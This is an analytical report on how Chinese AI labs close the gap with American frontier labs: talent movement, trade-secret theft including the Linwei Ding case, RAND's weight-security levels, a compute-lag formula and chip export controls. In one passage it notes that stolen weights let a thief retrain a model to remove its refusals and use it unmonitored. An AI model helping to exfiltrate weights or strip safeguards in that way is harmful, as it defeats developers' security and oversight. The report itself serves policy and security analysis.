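Wu and Yao show that Chinese and American labs compete for the same people to fill their top jobs. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that the labs don't compete for the same people, and that may be true of most jobs.

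ByteDance and Tencent gained leaders who had seen how a frontier lab chooses its projects and divides up its chips. Outsiders can't tell whether either man passed on a secret method, or how much he improved his new company's models. Both companies were hiring many other people at the same time. Yao had also published influential work on agents as a student at Princeton, and Tencent could have read it without hiring him.

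Moves within China are sometimes easier to link to a particular model. An industry insider told 36Kr that Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked on post-training for coding agents, one of Zhipu's strengths. His name is on the technical report for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the author list doesn't show which ideas came from Zhipu.

When researchers move between labs, a method that reaches one lab outside the agreement can soon reach the others. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed in a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, before they are hired.

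Research on other sciences suggests that the benefits spread beyond the people who move. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford University brief, covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences. After local scientists published their first paper with a scientist who had returned to China, their citation scores rose by about 8%, and by about 15% three years later. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a 17% improvement among local scientists who had never worked with one. Some of that improvement may be because improving institutions attract more returnees.

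### Pay and the pull of American labs

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, American pay was still about twice as high. Epoch AI thinks this is part of the reason most Chinese researchers who go to the United States stay there.

The pay gap may be closing at other Chinese companies. Ordinary AI researchers at the large firms now expect 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $280,000 to $420,000), according to 华尔街见闻. A year earlier they would have accepted about 1 million. A few people at the top earn more than 100 million yuan. But Meta has reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and American labs also have far more chips.

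The United States still gains a great deal from the movement of researchers between it and China. Of the 87 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed, 41 work for American companies. Stan reports that the share of AI researchers in the United States with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. There are few documented cases of senior staff moving directly from a Chinese frontier lab to an American one, so it is hard to say how much know-how reaches American labs that way.

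### Contracts and lawsuits

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions. Since 2024, state law has also rejected clauses signed elsewhere. British courts enforce reasonable clauses, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year. If inside knowledge gives a rival only a few months' lead, most of that lead would be gone after a year of paid leave. Chinese law allows non-compete periods of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

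American companies can still sue over trade secrets, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. California courts also won't block someone from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably draw on their old employer's secrets. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers to obtain its secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not any misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint. Companies have a much stronger case when an employee has copied files than when the employee just remembers what worked.

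### Visas, export rules and passports

Governments can control movement more directly. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to universities it links to China's military. It has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. These measures stop some people from learning an American lab's methods, but leave them free to work for a Chinese lab.

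US export rules also apply inside the country. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the conversation legally counts as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has certain kinds of protected status. This "deemed export" rule covers only technology on the control list and generally doesn't cover published research. To apply it to secret training methods, officials would have to describe them precisely enough for companies to know which conversations need a licence.

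The United States went further with chips in October 2022, when it barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. A similar rule could forbid citizens of member countries from working for labs outside the agreement, though it wouldn't bind a Chinese citizen who returned to China.

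China restricts travel as well. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. A government outside the agreement that restricts travel in this way protects its own labs' knowledge, but it may also discourage researchers abroad from returning.

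### Do restrictions drive researchers away?

Critics of such controls often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, and the army withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, the government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955 during talks over American prisoners. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian then led China's missile programme, which tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

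The American government was right that Qian's secrets would go out of date, but China mainly needed someone who could plan a programme and train engineers, and delaying him for five years did little to reduce his ability to do that. This is only one case, so it can't show how often restrictions backfire, and China also had Soviet missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960.

The China Initiative affected far more people. The Justice Department used it from 2018 to 2022 to pursue economic espionage, and many of its cases against academics collapsed. Yu Xie of Princeton University and his colleagues (2023) found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, with a faster increase after 2018. They also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, 61% of whom had thought about leaving. The pandemic and better jobs in China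 also contributed to the departures. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that the loss to the United States is less clear-cut than people usually assume.

Suspicion and visa trouble seem to have had little effect on established AI researchers. Only ten of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied went to China, even though the study period included the whole pandemic and most of the China Initiative. These problems probably do more to deter students who haven't yet come. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) warns that the United States would need major new investment to replace what foreign researchers contribute, and sees little sign of it.

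Milder rules can drive people away too. Matt Marx and colleagues found that after Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, more inventors left for states that didn't enforce them, and the most productive were the most likely to leave. A paid break between jobs for the few people who know a lab's latest methods would therefore be more likely to work than broad restrictions based on where someone was born, but even that could make some researchers choose another country from the start.

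An agreement might itself give researchers a reason to leave. If members stopped training larger models, some of their best researchers would lose the work they most wanted to do, and an outside lab could offer it to them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan had similar worries about weapons scientists, and funded a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of them to do civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed about 600 Russian scientists. A fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, but those with Western grants were less willing. A similar programme that paid 1,000 AI researchers $350,000 each would cost $350 million a year. The most senior would cost far more, and some would care more about the work than the money.

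## Theft of weights, code and trade secrets

Researchers who change jobs may lawfully use their skills and experience, but copying an employer's confidential files or breaking into a lab's computers is a crime. Theft is the only one of the four channels that could give an outside lab the weights of a closed frontier model, including one that its developer has never released.

### What a thief could take

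The size of a model's files is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, that gives

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

An ordinary portable drive can hold a terabyte of model weights. Copying them over a connection that carries a billion bits a second would take a little over two hours. If the developer's hardware limited data leaving the machines that store the weights to a million bits a second, copying would take 93 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice. But a research idea may fit on one page of about 3,000 characters, which the slower connection could send in a fortieth of a second.

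| Target | Rough size | What a thief needs to use it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte for a trillion weights at one byte each | Chips to run the model, and its design | Until the thief's own models are as good |
| Training code | A few megabytes | Chips for training, data, and engineers who can adapt the code | Months to years |
| Training data | About 40 gigabytes for a large fine-tuning set, and over 100 terabytes for pre-training | Chips for training, and a recipe | Years for general text, less for tasks that new models find easy |
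| Research ideas | A few sentences to a few pages | Chips, data and engineers | Weeks to years |

The sizes for code and data assume 50,000 lines of code, a fine-tuning set like OpenThoughts 3 and the 45 trillion tokens used to pre-train Inkling.

Stolen weights are easier to use than stolen code or trade secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief needs, which are the compute to run the model and its architecture, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The report puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the estimated cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief could also read the model's full reasoning, retrain the model to remove its refusals, and use it to train other models, all without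 a provider monitoring the activity.

Stolen weights are a complete copy of one model, but like openly released weights, they don't include the training data or the recipe that a lab would need to build the next one. A thief could improve the model with more RL, as Cognition did with Moonshot's open weights, but would have to develop or steal a recipe to pre-train a larger successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights do reveal some of the methods behind a model, but they consider certain research ideas more valuable than any single model because a lab can apply an idea to every model it trains afterwards. Their example is learning from human feedback. A lab that stole this method before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but it could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

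This distinction matters less as models get better at research. A stolen model that can write training code and run experiments would help the thief rediscover how it was trained, as long as the thief had enough chips to run both the model and the experiments.

Ideas are also harder to guard than weights. Most employees can do their jobs without copying the weights, but many need to know how a model works. At a RAND workshop, experts said that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A thief without the chips to use such an idea could still sell it to a lab that had them.

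### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of confidential Google files that included neither weights nor a training recipe. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and had taken more than 1,000 a year later. Less than a month after the first upload, he received emails from the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, who had offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company and kept working there until the end of 2023.

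The files described the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines and network cards that connect thousands of chips, and the software that divides work among them. A company could learn from the files how to build and run a large computing centre, but it would still need a factory able to make the chips. A Zhisuan document said of Google's system that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

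Google had reasonable defences. It logged transfers out of its network, limited access for staff travelling in China and restricted the files to employees who needed them, but Ding was one of those employees. Google caught him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies and didn't mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

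Sources differ on how much the former Google engineer took. The Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. At a later hearing, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The larger page count probably includes confidential pages that weren't part of the charges.

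Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

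On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, and Chhabria had said at the hearing that it didn't show what Ding intended when he took the files months earlier. In the ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

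Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

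Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but the Justice Department has not said that he built one. The case is therefore poor evidence of how much an outside lab gains from theft, but it suggests that employees can steal easily. Ding was apparently disorganised, yet his theft went undetected for a year and a half at a company with far more security staff than most AI labs.

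### Other thefts and intrusions

No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. As of 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Neither leak involved a break-in. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA models online after the company had given the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

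The known intrusions reached less valuable material. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In August 2025 xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI, another American company.

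Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In spring 2026 the training-data firm Mercor confirmed that attackers had breached it through a widely used piece of open-source software, and Meta paused its work with the company. Soon afterwards, Bloomberg reported that a few people had used a contractor's access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission. This let them send requests to the model but did not give them its weights. Companies also lose material by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic published around half a million lines of source code for Claude Code this way, though not for the model behind it.

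The lack of a known weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that had stolen a model could run it privately and leave little trace.

The labs' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still sending Claude millions of requests through false accounts. A lab that had Claude's weights would have had no reason to do this, because it could have generated the same answers, with the full reasoning, on its own chips. These labs therefore probably didn't have the weights of a current Claude model at the time. That doesn't rule out a theft by a Chinese intelligence agency that kept the model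 to itself, or thefts of research ideas, which could easily look like independent discoveries.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists. It identified 38 ways to attack a company, from exploiting faulty software to bribing employees, and defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

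| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult |
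| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Measures that probably need government help |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort by a state they are meant to withstand. The leading states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to withstand, but they use the kind SL5 is meant to withstand on only a handful of targets. Repeated attempts also raise a state's chance of success. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

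Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a matching scale for research ideas. It relies mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing secret work so that each person knows only part of it. At the fourth level, no single insider should be able to collect all of a company's important ideas, and staff must accept strict rules on foreign travel and remote work. At the fifth, the most sensitive work takes place in sealed facilities, possibly with living quarters on site. The experts they consulted largely agreed that such measures would be expensive and would slow research, but disagreed about whether they would be worth it. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams, which compartmentalisation prevents. A company might therefore protect its weights at level four and its ideas only at level two.

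### Where the leading labs stand

No leading lab is known to have published an independent assessment of its RAND security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the labs' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A lab that allowed this for its frontier models would not meet SL2.

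The companies' own statements suggest somewhat better protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It said these measures should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. This is close to SL3 but falls short on insiders.

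OpenAI has been less specific. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without approval. Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. In its 2025 safety framework, it recommends roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help people make biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Those recommendations are for future models, and outsiders can't tell from them what protection Google has today.

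Outside estimates are similar. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, put its fictional leading American lab at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in the first two levels of the scale for research ideas, and could probably begin on the third today. Nobody appears to be close to SL5. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for data centres came out only in May 2026, and an essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national sprint to reach that level.

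The leading labs therefore probably protect their weights at a level between SL2 and SL3, and their ideas less well, though much of this evidence dates from 2025 and security may have improved since. RAND designed neither level to stop a leading state targeting a particular lab. If China wanted a frontier model's weights badly enough, the labs' defences would probably not keep it out for long. An agreement that held back a dangerous capability would give China more reason to try to steal them.

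### What espionage did for the Soviet bomb

The best-studied case of a state stealing a rival's most important technology is the Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, was already passing information to Soviet intelligence when he joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb that included its main dimensions and how explosives would squeeze the core until it detonated. Other spies at Los Alamos confirmed parts of his description. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb on 29 August 1949.

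In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates one to two years and thinks Soviet physicists would otherwise have succeeded in 1951 or 1952. They were able to design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the programme, reduced the time saved by having scientists check the intelligence, which he suspected might be false.

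The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description for four years before the test, but for most of that time the programme lacked plutonium. Making plutonium required reactors fuelled with uranium, and the Soviet Union had mined very little uranium by 1945. Soviet teams searching occupied Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Yulii Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, later recalled a colleague's estimate that this find had saved about a year, which is not much less than the lower estimates of the time saved by all the espionage. The first production reactor started up in June 1948. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet programme. Most were miners, and only a few thousand did research.

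Like Fuchs's description of the bomb, stolen research ideas and training code would spare an outside lab some experiments, but the lab would still need chips to train a model, much as Soviet physicists needed plutonium. Ding's files resemble Fuchs's description even more closely, since they concerned the industrial side of AI and he would still have needed a supply of chips.

The comparison fails for weights because a thief can copy a finished model as often as they like, whereas nobody could have smuggled a working bomb out of Los Alamos and duplicated it in Moscow. The thief skips the training run, the stage of AI development that most resembles making plutonium, and needs chips only to run the copies. A few dozen chips can run one copy of a very large model, but serving a whole economy or doing research on the scale of a leading lab would take vastly more.

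The bomb design also kept its value longer. A plutonium bomb from 1945 was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but a four-year-old AI model is nearly worthless to a lab that wants to compete. Chinese labs lag by about seven months on average, which suggests that stolen weights would normally put such a lab about seven months ahead of its own work. If an agreement capped its members' models at a fixed level of capability, a model stolen at that level would stay at the frontier for as long as the cap held.

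## How the channels add up when computing power is limited

Distillation, published research, recruitment and theft all let a lab get more out of its chips, so we can express their combined effect as one compute multiplier and estimate how many months of lag it removes.

### A formula for the lag

Effective compute is the computing a lab uses, adjusted for the quality of its methods. A lab that doubles its chips and finds a method that needs half the compute has four times as much effective compute as before. Suppose that the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor g every year and that an outside lab has G times less. The channels give the outside lab a multiplier m that the frontier lab doesn't share. The outside lab then works at m/G of the frontier's level. L years ago, the frontier was at 1/g^L of its present level. Setting these equal gives the lag in years:

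L = ln(G/m) / ln(g)

If G and g are both 10 and the channels add nothing (m = 1), the lag is one year. If m is 3, in line with the several-fold saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation, the lag is ln(3.33)/ln(10) = 0.52 years, or just over six months. A multiplier of 3 shortens the lag by 5.7 months however large G is.

### Values for g and G

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Multiplying the two would put g between 10 and 30. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models that implies a factor of 2.7 for better methods, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, but the study stops in 2023,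 before the first reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared individual models and got a median factor of about 10 a year, which makes a g of 50 possible, though its results ranged from 2 to 400 and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

There is less evidence on G, because few labs publish what they spend. MiniMax and Z.ai had to do so when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compares their accounts with press reports of Anthropic's finances, in millions of dollars:

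| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Scaled up to a full year, compute spending was $240 million at MiniMax and $384 million at Z.ai, so Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as the two combined. Each lab can use only its own chips, though, so the gap each one faces is wider. For research and training alone, Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. These ratios overstate the gap if the Chinese companies' spending rose during the year, and understate it if a dollar bought them less computing. Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger and probably face a smaller gap.

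The gap may have widened since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

The formula gives these lags in months:

| | g = 10 | g = 15 | g = 30 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 10, m = 1 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| G = 10, m = 3 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
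| G = 20, m = 1 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| G = 20, m = 3 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

When the frontier moves faster, an outside lab's lag in months is shorter even though its model is no better, because the frontier passed that model's level more recently.

Growth at the frontier could slow, which would lengthen the lag for a given G. Part of the fivefold growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened 1.4-fold a year. It expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't keep doing once they use most of the world's AI chips. The computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If frontier training compute grew at that rate and methods improved threefold a year, g would be 7.5, and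 the lag for G = 10 and m = 3 would be about seven months.

We can also solve the formula for m using the observed lag, which has averaged about seven months for Chinese models. If the leading Chinese lab has 11 to 22 times less compute than the frontier and g is between 10 and 30, m must be between about 1.5 and 6. That range is consistent with the estimates for distillation but doesn't confirm them, because this m also includes the lab's own inventions and any tuning to public tests.

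### What the formula leaves out

A method that helps both sides equally raises g but leaves G/m unchanged. Much published research is like this, because American labs read Chinese papers too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured larger savings at larger scales, so some shared methods widen the gap. If a new method cuts the computing power a frontier lab needs by a factor of 3 and the computing power a smaller lab needs by a factor of 2.5, a tenfold gap becomes a twelvefold one.

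The formula also treats m as available at once, but an outside lab has to train before it can benefit. If the lab needs a new three-month training run and g is 10, the frontier's effective compute will grow 1.8-fold during the run. A lab whose m equalled its G would be level with the frontier according to the formula, but it would still be at least three months behind on anything it copied through such a run. The delay is shorter for material that the lab can add late in training.

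We also can't simply multiply the gains from separate channels. Suppose distillation alone gives a gain of 3, published research 1.5 and recruitment 1.5. If these gains were independent, m would be 6.75 and the lag would be about two months, with G and g at 10. But the lab might learn how to train a reasoning model from a set of reasoning traces, a paper on RL or a former OpenAI engineer, and it only needs to learn this once. If the overlap were complete, m would stay at 3 and the lag at six months. Channels can also reinforce each other, since an engineer who has run RL on thousands of chips will get more out of the same traces.

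Because the channels overlap, closing one of them, or one provider's part of it, is less effective. If a lab loses a teacher worth 3 and finds another worth 2, its lag rises from 6.3 months to 8.4, rather than to the 12 it would reach without a replacement. Moonshot may have made a similar switch. It started distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to a Reuters report cited in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

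Finally, m isn't constant, because a teacher's answers add less as the student nears the best model it could become by training on them. The shortest lags in the table are therefore the least reliable. If m were larger than G, the formula would put the outside lab ahead of the frontier, which distillation is very unlikely to do.

### If the strongest models stay internal

Epoch AI notes that frontier labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. How much this would weaken distillation depends on how long they held the models back. If a frontier lab releases its models after two months, an outside lab that is six months behind can still query models well ahead of its own. If the frontier lab waits a year, and G and g are both 10, the best model on sale is no better than one the outside lab could train unaided. Distillation then adds little,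 m falls towards 1, and the outside lab's lag behind the internal frontier grows from six months to about a year.

Published research also becomes less useful, because rivals can't aim to match a model that nobody has announced. Recruitment and theft are then the main ways to learn the newest methods. Someone who leaves the frontier lab may know how it trained a model that outsiders have never seen.

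Theft of weights doesn't fit the formula well, because a stolen model replaces a training run instead of reducing the computing power needed for one. The outside lab has a frontier model on the day of the theft, then falls a day further behind each day until it steals another or its own models catch up. A state that stole the newest internal model every six months would be three months behind on average, however few chips it had for training. But with a tenth of the frontier lab's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model.

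Holding models back for long would be expensive for their developers, because sales help pay for chips. Anthropic's revenue covered 46% of its expenses in 2025, even though it was selling access to its models.

### If AI speeds up research at the frontier

A frontier lab can also use its best models to improve its own methods, and it has the chips to run more copies of them than an outside lab can. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. By October, it had found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That doesn't show how much faster their research goes.

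Suppose compute grows fivefold a year on both sides and methods improve threefold, so g is 15. With G at 10 and m at 3, the lag is a little over five months. Now suppose AI raises the frontier lab's yearly improvement in methods from threefold to ninefold, while the outside lab continues as before. After allowing for m, the frontier lab's advantage in effective compute grows from 3.3-fold to tenfold after one year and thirtyfold after two. The lag grows much more slowly, to about seven months after one year and 11 after two, because the frontier lab now advances further each month. Measuring the gap in months would then make the outside lab look closer than it is.

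The speed-up would be smaller if outside labs could use the same models for their own research. The American agencies say MiniMax's staff already write software with Claude Code. If the frontier labs kept their strongest models internal, they would keep more of the speed-up for themselves, but those models would become more valuable to steal.

### Why compute remains the limit

A lab can learn through the channels which training run to do, but it still needs chips for that run, for experiments, for reinforcement learning and for serving customers.

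Epoch AI concludes that the channels probably don't make up for a tenfold compute gap. It expects distillation to narrow the gap several-fold, but expects less advantage from copied methods because knowledge also flows back to the leading labs. It also doubts that labs with little compute will invent better methods faster than richer rivals, which can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models changing the result. However, reasoning models were themselves a breakthrough by OpenAI, one of the labs with the most compute.

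The channels also give a mostly one-off gain, while a compute gap can widen every year. If the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year and an outside lab's grows only 2.5-fold, G doubles annually. With g at 15, each doubling adds about three months to the lag. A multiplier of 3 removes about five months, so the widening gap would cancel it out in 19 months. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs hasn't changed much so far, and this may be why the capability gap hasn't either. But Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the capability gap may be widening.

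### Rented and smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have still obtained some through smuggling and rented others in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, confirmed in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that Chinese companies' operations abroad also need a licence to receive such chips (BIS 2026). But until November, a Chinese lab could use chips owned by a Malaysian company, for example, without importing any.

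Renting has become a major source of computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but made that forecast in October, before the American rules changed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, cites *The Information* as saying that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

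American labs have much more computing power than the million H100-equivalents shared by all the Chinese companies that rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and the five leading American labs together were using about 6.1 million.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

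A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the export restrictions by renting computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. KIberblick estimates that this equals about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

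The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are connected to work as one. It also covers chips that went to a permitted customer and later switched to serving a Chinese one. Companies now generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as well, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat should matter more to operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips than to those that already have all they need. Chinese labs could also try to spread their work over many small, unconnected sites. That would work poorly for a large pre-training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data, but it might work for generating RL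 attempts.

On 24 November the department added seven companies to its Entity List, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports. One is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The other six are affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American officials have investigated since 2024 on suspicion of routing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips or other controlled technology to any of the seven companies. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Megaspeed has not commented, and Singapore is conducting its own investigation.

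Smuggling and renting can involve the same companies. According to *The Business Times*, *The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, one of the listed affiliates, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

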